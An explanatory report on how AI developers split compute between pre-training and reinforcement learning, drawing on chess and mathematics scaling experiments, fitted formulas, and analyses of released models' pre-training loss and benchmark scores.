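Compute for a small training stage can be multiplied with a proportionally small cut to a large one. Suppose a developer changes the split from 95% pre-training and 5% RL to 68% and 32%. Pre-training compute falls by 0.15 orders of magnitude, while RL compute grows by 0.81. The change therefore improves the model unless a tenfold increase in pre-training compute helps more than about 5.6 times as much as a tenfold increase in RL compute. The original 5% would be the best share for RL only if the tenfold increase in pre-training helped 19 times as much.

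The score changes little near the best split. If $a$ is three times $b$, the best RL share is 25%. A share of 15% or 40% lowers the score by less than a tenth of what a tenfold increase in RL compute adds, but a share of 1% lowers it by slightly more than that full amount.

Real training departs from this formula. A base model that never succeeds learns nothing from a small amount of RL. RL scores on a fixed set of problems also tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so $b$ shrinks once training passes the midpoint, and the best RL share then falls as the budget grows. If a better base model learns faster, more pre-training also raises $b$.

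### A small copy of the pipeline in chess

In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues measured these effects by training the same kinds of model many times, varying the amount of training at each stage. They chose chess because a program can check every move and models small enough to train dozens of times can still play it.

The study used models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, pre-trained on up to 52 billion tokens of human chess games from Lichess. SFT then taught the models to write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing a move. During RL, the models attempted puzzles with a single correct line of play and earned a reward only if they found every move in it.

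The team ran RL on models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, each with several amounts of pre-training, for a total of 36 combinations. They measured the compute used in each stage by counting arithmetic operations. Pre-training a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6N$ operations per token. RL takes about $10N$: $2N$ to generate the token, $2N$ to check it against the reference model, and $6N$ to update the policy. An RL token therefore takes about two-thirds more operations than a pre-training token. Hardware runs the two stages with different efficiency, so the best split of GPU-hours could differ from the best split of operations.

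### How pre-training affects later RL

Shen and colleagues summarized the runs in one formula for pass@1 on puzzles of medium difficulty:

$$S = f(L) + g(N,D)\,\log_{10}\!\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{10^{20}}.$$

Here $L$ is the pre-training loss, $D$ is the number of pre-training tokens, and $f(L)$ is the score after $10^{20}$ operations of RL. The slope $g$ is how many points each tenfold increase in RL compute adds, so it corresponds to $b$ in the simpler formula.

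The fitted level is

$$f(L) = 0.03 + 130\,e^{-12.85L}.$$

A model with a loss of 0.50 would reach a pass@1 of about 24% at that amount of RL, and one with a loss of 0.45 would reach about 43%, so a small difference in loss can become a large difference in puzzle-solving. The rank correlation between pre-training loss and the final score was 0.93 at $10^{16}$ operations of RL and 0.99 at $10^{20}$. The differences between base models remained after more RL, and their ranking by final score moved closer to their ranking by pre-training loss.

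Models with more pre-training also learned faster. The researchers fitted

$$g(N,D) = g_0 + g_D\log_{10}D + g_N\log_{10}N,$$

and refitted it four times, leaving out one model size each time. Ten times as many pre-training tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 points per tenfold step of RL, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. On the easiest puzzles this pattern broke down, because the strongest models were already close to the maximum score and had little left to gain.

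The formula predicts a run's overall level better than how it changes during the run. When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from model size and token count alone, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. But many runs rose only a little, and for the median run, a flat line at its own average would have fitted better than the prediction. This is a weakness for planning how to divide compute, because the best split depends on the slopes. Using the measured pre-training loss instead of a predicted one cut the error roughly in half.

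### Where the best split fell

For a given model and total budget, the team compared all the ways to split the compute between pre-training and RL. With small budgets, putting nearly all the compute into pre-training worked best, because extra RL did not make up for a weaker pre-trained model. The best share for RL grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

Part of that rise comes from keeping the model small. A 20-million-parameter model soon gains little from more games, while a developer with more compute could switch to a larger model that still benefits from them. When the team also used the fitted formula to choose the model size, the best RL share rose more slowly, from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice to about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model did. The best number of pre-training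 tokens stayed close to the Chinchilla recommendation for the same pre-training compute, so a developer planning for RL would not need a very different base model.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because a range of RL shares gives predicted scores within half a point of the maximum. The whole range shifts toward higher RL shares as the budget grows, so the trend is more reliable than any single percentage.

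Chess may also favor RL more than language does. In the team's fit of the pre-training law, a tenfold increase in games cut the data term by 79%, compared with 48% for text under Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants. Returns from more pre-training data therefore diminish sooner in chess, which leaves more room for RL as budgets grow.

The results above are for pass@1, and the best split was different for pass@16. The smallest model's pass@16 improved sharply at the start of RL and then slowly, but the larger models' pass@16 barely improved and sometimes got slightly worse. Extra pre-training often raised the larger models' pass@16 more than the same compute spent on RL. A developer who plans to sample many answers and check them should therefore spend a larger share of the compute on pre-training than one who needs the first answer to be right.

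### What RL changed in the choice of moves

Using chess also allowed Shen and colleagues to calculate the probability of every legal move before and after RL, which gave more detail than the two scores. They did this for a 50-million-parameter model, averaging over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle.

If RL only made the model more confident in its existing preferences, the new move probabilities would equal the old ones raised to some power and rescaled, with the same power in every position. This rule explained 68% of the variation in the centered log-probabilities after 50 steps of RL, but only 56% after 750. On average, RL did sharpen the model's preferences, but it increasingly changed them in ways that differed between positions.

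The team then tracked how RL changed the probability of the correct move in each position. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's top three choices already, and RL made it more likely. On hard puzzles, RL often lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also often made a wrong move that the model already favored more likely, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. The second effect helps explain why pass@16 rose so little, because a model that becomes more certain of a wrong move needs more attempts to find the right one.

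One hard puzzle showed both effects. The pre-trained model assigned about 95% of the probability to a single wrong move. SFT spread the probability over many moves. RL eventually made the correct move the most likely, but a different wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

During RL, the reasoning traces also came to include more candidate moves and better predictions of the opponent's replies, but they did not extend further ahead. Even after 1,000 steps, few traces contained the first four correct moves of a long solution. More RL of this kind might therefore do little for problems that require looking far ahead.

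### From chess to mathematics and larger budgets

To see whether the pattern holds for ordinary text, Shen and colleagues pre-trained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages. They took 14 versions of the model, pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, gave each the same SFT, and ran RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Versions with lower pre-training loss again scored higher after RL, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pre-training tokens.

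This supports the chess findings that loss is linked to final score and that better-trained models learn faster. It covers only one model size, and the team did not use it to work out the best split for mathematics, so the 20 to 28% range comes only from the chess experiments.

Even the chess result is risky to extrapolate. The typical error in predicting the 680-million-parameter runs rose to 4.8 percentage points when the predictions were based only on smaller models. The linear term for RL also can't hold indefinitely, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. If gains from RL level off before gains from pre-training do, the best share of compute for RL could stop rising at budgets larger than any in the study.

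*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) describes one way that could happen in theory. It reduces each stage to a single-layer network that can be analyzed mathematically. In this model, pre-training learns which features of the data matter, SFT corrects individual decisions using labels that are sometimes wrong, and RL gives a reward only if every decision in a sequence is right.

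RL starts slowly because complete successes are rare at first, and some SFT beforehand shortens this slow phase. The same effect appeared in a real 1-billion-parameter language model on grade-school mathematics, where performance with RL alone stayed near zero at first.

When Patel and colleagues divided the budget among all three stages in the theoretical model, pre-training got the largest share of compute. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose at first, then fell. More SFT before RL also improved the final score after RL, so at large budgets extra SFT helped more than extra RL. Noisier SFT labels shifted the best split toward RL, which used error-free rewards.

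Shen and colleagues always used the same SFT recipe, so their budgets could not shift toward SFT in this way, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. The theoretical model is far simpler than a language model and keeps the pre-trained features frozen, so the point at which its RL share starts to fall has no direct counterpart in real training. Still, an RL share that rises over one range of budgets may fall over another.

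### When more pre-training stops helping

The formula for $S$ assumes that pre-training adds the same number of points with every tenfold increase. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that performance on the tasks developers care about can level off as pre-training increases. They trained more than 100 language models with 1 or 4 billion parameters from scratch, varying the amount of training at each stage.

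For the 1-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on standard tests of language understanding rose from about 46% with 20 billion pre-training tokens to 52% with 80 billion, but increased by less than one percentage point more with 160 billion. Gains after SFT and RL leveled off at a similar stage. On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, some scores fell when pre-training went past 160 billion tokens.

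The next table shows the mathematics accuracy of five of these models. Compute figures are for general pre-training, relative to the smallest run. All five models also trained on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, before SFT.

| Parameters | Pre-training tokens | Relative compute | After SFT (%) | After SFT and RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 80B | 1 | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| 1B | 160B | 2 | 12.8 | 17.5 |
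| 1B | 320B | 4 | 14.1 | 20.1 |
| 4B | 80B | 4 | 11.3 | 15.7 |
| 4B | 160B | 8 | 22.0 | 27.8 |

RL added between four and six points to every model, but the larger differences came from the base models. Quadrupling the tokens for the small model added about two points, while doubling them for the larger one added twelve. When the two models used equal compute for general pre-training, the small one trained on 320 billion tokens beat the larger one trained on 80 billion, even though the larger model used more compute in the mathematical stage. A developer can therefore waste compute by choosing a model too large to train properly or one too small to benefit from more text.

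Oddly, the larger model trained on 80 billion tokens did slightly worse than a model a quarter its size trained on the same number of tokens. The training settings may have suited the larger model poorly, so the exact point at which it becomes worthwhile is uncertain.

Accuracy also leveled off during RL, after about 150,000 to 200,000 problems. When the team repeated a set of 100,000 problems, pass@16 fell after about four epochs, while the share of correct answers among solved problems kept rising. With a total of 100,000 examples to divide between SFT and RL, giving more to SFT helped most on mathematics, the subject of the training, and giving 90% to RL helped most on other kinds of reasoning.

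Shen and colleagues offer an explanation for the leveling off. If the score after RL follows pre-training loss, and each further step of pre-training lowers that loss by less, the final score must also rise by less. The leveling off would then occur because further pre-training improves the starting point only slightly, not because too much pre-training makes RL work badly.

The kind of text also matters when dividing the budget. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model that went straight from general pre-training to SFT scored 6% on grade-school mathematics. With 50 billion tokens of mathematical text in between, it scored 19%, and replacing 8 billion of those tokens with general text raised this to 21%. Without the mathematical stage, adding RL sometimes gave worse results than SFT alone.

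Bansal and colleagues found that suitable pre-training text increased the gains from RL more than model size did, and that it took less compute. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the original 50 billion raised pre-training compute by about 20%, while going from 1 to 4 billion parameters raised it fourfold. The larger model scored higher both before and after RL, but its gain from RL was no larger. The team trained every RL run until it stopped improving, so the experiment compares the final gains from RL rather than the speed of improvement.

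Pre-training can also provide some of the gains that would otherwise come from RL. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on synthetic word problems, RL raised pass@128 on the hardest problems by more than 22 points when pre-training had included a limited number of fairly hard ones. When pre-training covered such problems thoroughly, RL added little, but the final scores were higher. A small gain from RL can therefore reflect good pre-training, and a developer who judges each stage by its own gain could cut the wrong one.

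### Choosing a model for a fixed RL budget

Many developers start from a released family of base models instead of pre-training their own, and have to decide which size to train further. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied this choice with seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each with GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems, repeated every setting three times, and measured the failure rate $F$ on 500 new problems.

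They fitted

$$\log F = -k(N)\log C_{\text{RL}} + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{k_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}.$$

The exponent $k$ measures how efficiently a model turns RL compute into fewer failures. It grows with model size but can't exceed $k_{\max}$. For the base models, one of the fits gives $k_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0 = 13.1$ billion parameters. The table lists the share of failures that ten times the RL compute would remove, calculated from those constants, and the models' final pass rates.

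| Parameters | Failures removed by ten times the RL compute | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1% | 7.0% |
| 3B | 6% | 18.2% |
| 7B | 10% | 33.8% |
| 14B | 15% | 45.0% |
| 32B | 20% | 54.0% |
| 72B | 23% | 60.7% |

Larger models usually started better and improved faster for the same compute. But the advantage leveled off, and the 32B model was initially ahead of the 72B model at equal compute. The 72B model uses 2.25 times as much compute per token, so the 32B model can train for more than twice as many steps on the same budget. A developer with a small RL budget may therefore do better with the second-largest model, though the largest is the better choice for longer training.

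The same form also fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, though their scores were lower. It describes the part of training where improvement is steady and, unlike an S-shaped curve, doesn't level off before failures reach zero, so it shouldn't be used to predict very long runs. Training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but hardly changed scores in programming or science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

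Tan and colleagues count only RL compute, which leaves out the pre-training that gave the 72B model its better start. Their results can help a developer choose between existing models, but they don't show whether to pre-train a 72B model or to pre-train a 32B one and use the saved compute for RL.

Before RL became central, Biao Zhang and colleagues studied a similar question for SFT in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024). They derived a law in which the effects of model size and fine-tuning data multiply. As Qi and colleagues summarize it, fine-tuning results depended more on model size than on the amount of pre-training text. In the chess study, by contrast, the speed of learning during RL depended more on pre-training tokens than on model size. These results don't directly conflict, because they concern different kinds of training and the chess result is about the rate of improvement,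 but they make it unsafe to apply a rule for SFT to RL.

After choosing a model, the developer still has to divide the RL budget. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) splits it into generating answers, scoring them and updating the policy. Its experiments used LoRA to train Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics.

When simple rules scored the 3B policy's answers, the policy earned the highest reward with about 72% of compute going to updates. With a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, the best share for updates was about 44%. The process reward model had 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the policy, so running it used a noticeable part of the budget. The lower share therefore doesn't mean that the policy needed less learning.

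The best split also depended on the test. Accuracy on new mathematics problems was usually highest with the most updates, while a separate model judging the quality of the reasoning scored a middle setting highest. These differences are small. The best accuracy under each kind of reward ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 problems, with a standard error of about two points. The experiment is stronger evidence that the compute budget should include scoring than that any one reward or split is best. Wilhelm and Kao found that they could use small pilot runs to tell whether a setup needed many updates or fewer, but choosing a split this way did not improve the reward in new runs.

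### Costs outside training compute

All these experiments measure the budget in operations rather than money. A stage that uses little compute can still be expensive if it needs human labels. Patel and colleagues leave the cost of labels out of their budget and name this as a limitation. Bansal and colleagues had about 23 worked solutions for each mathematics problem, and SFT on all of them gave a higher pass@32 than RL. But collecting that many solutions usually requires expensive human work or answers from a leading model, while RL needed only the final answer to each problem.

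If each unit of RL compute comes with a fixed cost for labels, the best share of *money* for RL under the formula for $S$ is still $b/(a+b)$, but that money buys less training. Suppose the best share is 25% and labels double the cost of RL. The developer then spends 75% of the money on pre-training compute, 12.5% on RL compute and 12.5% on labels, and RL's share of compute falls from 25% to about 14%.

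Labels and problems can be reused for more than one pass. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed while using fewer distinct problems, and found that repeating each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm. At 100 repetitions, the models overfitted. Within limits, reuse therefore reduces the number of distinct problems needed for a given amount of training when a program can check the answers. Reuse helps less with preference data, which becomes outdated as the policy changes.

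Serving a model to users also takes compute, and a larger model needs more of it. Generating a token takes about $2N$ operations, a third of what training on one takes. Qi and colleagues compared a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 320 billion tokens and a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 80 billion tokens. General pre-training took about $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations for each. Generating a trillion tokens for users would take another $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations with the small model and $8 \times 10^{21}$ with the large one, more than four times the compute used for its pre-training.

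A developer who expects heavy use therefore has a reason to choose a smaller model and train it for longer than the Chinchilla approach recommends. Shen and colleagues cite work by Roberts and colleagues (2026) in which this longer training can be the best use of compute once the budget includes sampling several answers. RL can also increase the compute needed to serve a model. If it doubles the length of the model's answers, the compute per answer rises about as much as it would from doubling the model's size.

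When several products share a base model, the best amount of RL compute for each product is smaller relative to the base model's. Suppose a company builds ten products on one base model and gives each its own RL, and the same $a$ and $b$ apply to all ten. Maximizing the sum of the ten scores gives a combined RL share of $b/(a+b)$, the same as for a single product. If that is 25%, the company uses 75% of its compute on the base model and 2.5% on RL for each product. Someone who compared only one product's RL with the base model would see an RL share of about 3% and might conclude that the company was neglecting RL.

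The split also depends on how much RL carries over between products. Ten teams that each train a model to write code would repeat much of the same work, which the company could instead do once before the products diverge. A company that starts from an openly released base model doesn't need to do the pre-training itself, so it chooses among more RL, better data and a different base model.

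## What released models show about the base model's share of progress

The budget experiments used models small enough to train dozens of times. Widely used models are far larger, and nobody outside a laboratory can retrain one with less pre-training or more reinforcement learning (RL). Outsiders have to compare released models that differ mostly in one stage, or fit trends across many models. Until November 2026 they had little evidence to work with, because the leading laboratories did not publish their models' pre-training loss.

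### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

For its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI tested the base model and the same model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, including the SAT and the GRE. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed what the model could do.

That fits the view in *LIMA* that post-training mainly teaches format, which was probably about right for the RLHF of 2023. But the comparison is weak evidence about the RL with checkable answers that came a year later. Multiple-choice questions suit a base model, which only has to continue the text with the right letter, and RLHF in 2023 mostly rewarded answers people liked rather than correct solutions to hard problems.

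The GPT-4 base model's confidence in its answers closely matched how often it was right, but RLHF made the match much looser. A post-trained model is no longer simply predicting text, so laboratories that want to track pre-training measure the base model's loss.

### OpenAI's loss series

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, still holds that most of a model's ability comes from pre-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes other AI methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence gained by training a predictor on a very large body of data. Alongside this argument, he published the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss.

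The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. The typical probability the model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40%, and then to more than 45%. Although these steps look small, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki's chart places such abilities beside the loss at which they appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied that nobody had predicted which ability would arrive at which loss. The link therefore describes past progress and would be hard to use to forecast the next ability.

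In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the series for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to loss against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If the loss figures are accurate, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, except for the larger GPT-4.5, came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

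In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) thinks that public information explains most of why the loss then started falling so quickly. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of unused compute to scale up with. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

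Extra compute alone is unlikely to explain the further fall in OpenAI's loss from 0.9 to 0.8. Toby Ord wrote for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.034 between the two. At that rate, the further fall would take roughly a thousand times as much compute, or more if returns diminish, which OpenAI can't plausibly have added in a year. Better data, better training methods or changes in what the test measures must account for most of the drop.

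Better data may well explain much of the improvement in base models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over those years, better data multiplied effective compute by 12.0, and better recipes multiplied it by 3.7. Their runs used at most $10^{19}$ operations, which is tiny by current standards, so the ratio may differ for frontier models.

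### What the test text may distort

Patel and Han compared their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. A model predicts a text better if its training data resemble that text, so loss on a fixed test would favor models trained on some collections over others.

Ord raises the same problem with OpenAI's series. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss on code could fall much faster than their loss on text in general. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the test code, later models might also predict it better for that reason. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but says it's possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test text.

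The tokens may also have changed. GPT-4o introduced a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with about twice the vocabulary of GPT-4's. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens, which are harder to predict because they contain more text. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 would then hide a real improvement of 0.05. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. The change could make the flat period look flatter than it was, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026.

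Even a perfect series would leave the size of the improvement uncertain, because nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach on this text. If that minimum is 0.7, going from 0.91 to 0.80 removes about half of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.3, the same drop removes less than a fifth.

The series also can't show whether returns diminish more slowly in pre-training than in post-training, because it plots loss against dates. If a laboratory uses a hundred times as much compute, its loss can fall steeply even if the returns on that compute are poor. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as confirmation that pre-training has continued to improve, but would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

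### Similar loss, different capability

Anthropic responded with its own loss curve two weeks later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss leaves out everything that RL adds.

His examples are close to a natural experiment because they include models with nearly the same pre-training loss but very different abilities. The table gives his figures for OpenAI's models, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces them. AECI is a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale.

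| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, but still scored 12 points below o3. The pattern is similar but smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

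These figures show that post-training can improve a model substantially. A base model with roughly GPT-4's loss supported far more ability than OpenAI had drawn out of it by 2023. OpenAI's best score from the research group Epoch AI rose from 147.1 in April 2025 (o3) to 155.1 in December (GPT-5.2 Pro), while the loss barely moved.

The comparison does not show how much of the 22 points came from RL itself, because the reasoning models also write far more before they answer. Two base models with the same average loss can also differ on the text that matters for a task. For example, a laboratory could add mathematics and code in mid-training while barely changing the loss on some other kind of text. Kaplan also warns that training choices and the format of the test can change the number. Laboratories measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves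 but not the values.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that it is unclear how much further post-training can go without a better base model. They find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI system better than human AI researchers. If so, the limit set by the base model would be far above current performance, but this hasn't been tested with any released model.

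### Ivanov's estimate at fixed perplexity

Anyone can download open-weight models and measure their loss. Ivanov did this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) to estimate how fast models improve when base-model loss stays the same. He included every reasoning model with an ECI score and an available base model, except one that was too large for his hardware. The 19 models he included have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026.

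For each model $i$, he predicted the index score from two things, the base model's log-perplexity $\ell_i$ and the release date $t_i$ of the post-trained model:

$$\text{ECI}_i = a - b\,\ell_i + g\,t_i + \text{error}.$$

The coefficient $g$ measures how much higher a model scores, on average, than a model with the same base perplexity released a year earlier. The estimate is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The formula explains 90% of the variance in scores.

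Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. This estimate suggests that if base models stopped improving, the best open-weight models would still improve at about half that rate.

Ivanov tested the models on nine datasets rather than a single codebase. The datasets fall into three groups (web text, code and miscellaneous), and all were written after the models' training data ended. He also adjusted for differences between tokenizers. His main result was nearly the same for each group, which he takes as a sign that Ord's objection about code doesn't matter much. That seems right for his own estimate, but the result is weaker support for OpenAI's series, since the models are different and OpenAI may have changed the share of code in its training data more sharply than the open developers did.

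It is tempting to read the 52% as post-training's share of progress and the rest as pre-training's. But a date is not a training method. It stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months and that perplexity doesn't capture:

- Newer models may think for longer before answering, which raises scores without any better training.
- Developers of open models can train on the outputs of stronger models, and those teachers also improve each year. A laboratory at the frontier has no stronger teacher to learn from.
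- Developers learn which benchmarks people watch, and choose training problems accordingly.
- Newer base models may be better in ways that perplexity misses. If their pre-training text includes more worked solutions, they start RL with better coverage of hard problems.

The last of these creates a general statistical problem. When base-model quality improves over time and a regression includes only an imperfect measure of it, the regression attributes some of the effect of better base models to the date. The 52% estimate of post-training's share would then be too high.

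The regression could also overstate the base model's share, because it adds the effect of perplexity to the effect of time, as if post-training helped every base model equally. In the chess experiments, better-trained base models gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. The regression can attribute that extra gain to perplexity, even though a model needs RL to achieve it.

All 19 models are reasoning models, so the estimate covers only the slower improvement that followed the jump from ordinary chat models to reasoning models. That jump was about 15 points between GPT-4o and o1. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially if a cap on perplexity pushed developers to put all their effort into post-training and longer thinking.

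OpenAI's series suggests that the share of progress made at a nearly fixed loss varies over time. When the company's pre-training was stuck, almost all of its progress was of this kind. Its loss has fallen quickly since February 2026, so the share is probably much lower now. This share reflects which stage a developer managed to improve in a given year, and is weaker evidence of which stage could have improved.

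### Better training or longer thinking

A model trained with RL on checkable problems typically writes thousands of tokens before it answers. Its higher score can come from better reasoning per token or simply from more tokens. Both appear as gains after pre-training, but only better reasoning per token is a return on training.

Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that most of the early gain came from the extra tokens. He uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in 2024. One shows accuracy on AIME rising with RL compute, and the other shows it rising with the compute used for thinking at inference. Both charts have logarithmic compute axes, and the RL line is about half as steep.

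On a logarithmic compute axis, a line with half the slope needs the square of the compute multiple to produce the same gain. In OpenAI's chart, a hundred times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%. By Ord's reading, the same gain from RL would take ten thousand times as much RL compute. He then used outside estimates that a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute gives roughly the same gain as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Pre-training compute grows about a hundredfold from one numbered GPT model to the next, so matching that gain with RL alone would take $1{,}000^2$, or a million, times as much RL compute.

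Returns would then diminish very steeply, which goes beyond his argument that RL supplies little information per episode. But this claim extrapolates a long way from two lines for one model on one competition. Because pass rates follow an S-shaped curve, the slope also depends heavily on which part of the curve a chart covers.

Ord's division also depends on how one assigns credit. In an earlier analysis, he compared the previous version of Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off. Anson Ho and Arden Berg had used the same models to attribute about half of the gain to RL and half to longer thinking. Ord noticed that even with reasoning off, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so some of the gain they credited to RL was due to length.

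But RL taught these models to use the extra length well. Without that training, a base model given ten times as many tokens would probably gain much less. If longer answers help only a model that has had RL, then removing either the RL or the extra length removes most of the gain, and there is no natural reason to credit all of it to one of them. Ord's split is most useful for the narrower purpose of predicting who pays, because training costs are incurred once, while longer answers add to the cost of every use.

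Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the worrying interpretation that progress depends on ever more expensive answers. One proposed check uses METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, in human working time. If the cost of running a model doubles faster than that length does, each hour of equivalent human work is getting more expensive. If not, rising costs may only reflect longer tasks. This argument addresses whether the trend can last, not how much of the progress came from longer thinking. Models could have gained most of their ability that way and still be cheap compared with the people who would otherwise do the work.

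Later releases haven't settled the matter. When OpenAI introduced o3 in April 2025, it said it had increased both training compute and inference by another order of magnitude over o1, so the 6.5-point rise in AECI from o1 to o3 is the result of both. If each increased tenfold, RL would account for a third of the rise, or about two points, by Ord's slopes. But those slopes come from AIME and may not apply to a broad index.

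Other evidence comes from when progress sped up. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running comment thread, the frontier's rate of improvement on ECI roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. This acceleration came from OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. The rate for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

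Nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL for reasoning caused both changes and reached Anthropic later. The staggered timing helps rule out causes that affected the whole industry at once, such as better chips, because they would not produce two separate breaks. However, it can't separate the effect of large-scale RL from that of longer thinking, since the two would have arrived together at each company. Another possible explanation for the second break is that coding agents had begun to speed up AI development itself.

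Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures but followed a single straight line over the same period on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training hasn't focused on such restricted settings. One would expect this result if RL mainly improves the kinds of task it covers, as Ord guesses. But this is one benchmark, and its limits on attempts and tools also prevent a model from using as much compute as it can elsewhere.

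In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing down its steps closely tracks improvements in pre-training. Requiring models to answer immediately comes closer to isolating what pre-training contributes, because it removes a large confounder, the benefit of a longer chain of reasoning.

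The finding suggests that pre-training largely determines how much a model can work out internally for each token, while RL teaches it to link many such steps in writing. The quality of written reasoning would then depend on how much the model can do per token, because a model that does more in each step needs fewer steps and has fewer chances to make a mistake. But the finding is a correlation across stages of development, so it doesn't rule out that RL could improve unwritten reasoning.

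### Why the shares overlap

A laboratory preparing a release has every reason to put all its improvements into the same model, whereas a controlled experiment would change one thing at a time. Epoch AI describes this problem for the arrival of reasoning models, when more inference, heavier RL and written reasoning all appeared within a few months. A new base model usually comes with new post-training as well, so even a clean series of losses would not show what the new base model would have scored with the old post-training.

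The effects of a better base model and more RL also aren't additive. Suppose that a better base model alone raises a score by 5 points, more RL alone raises it by 10, and the two together raise it by 20. If the developer improves the base model first, pre-training gets 5 points of credit and RL gets 15. If the developer adds the RL first, each gets 10. No further data would show which division is correct.

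Post-training can also improve later base models. A model trained with RL to solve hard problems can write millions of worked solutions, which developers can add to the next model's pre-training text. The next base model will then predict such solutions better and may solve more problems before it undergoes any RL. On a chart of pre-training loss, this improvement appears to come from pre-training, although the useful text came from earlier RL.

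Text from the web has the same influence, because people publish reasoning models' answers there. Every base model trained since o1 may have absorbed some of these answers, even if its developer never set out to collect them.

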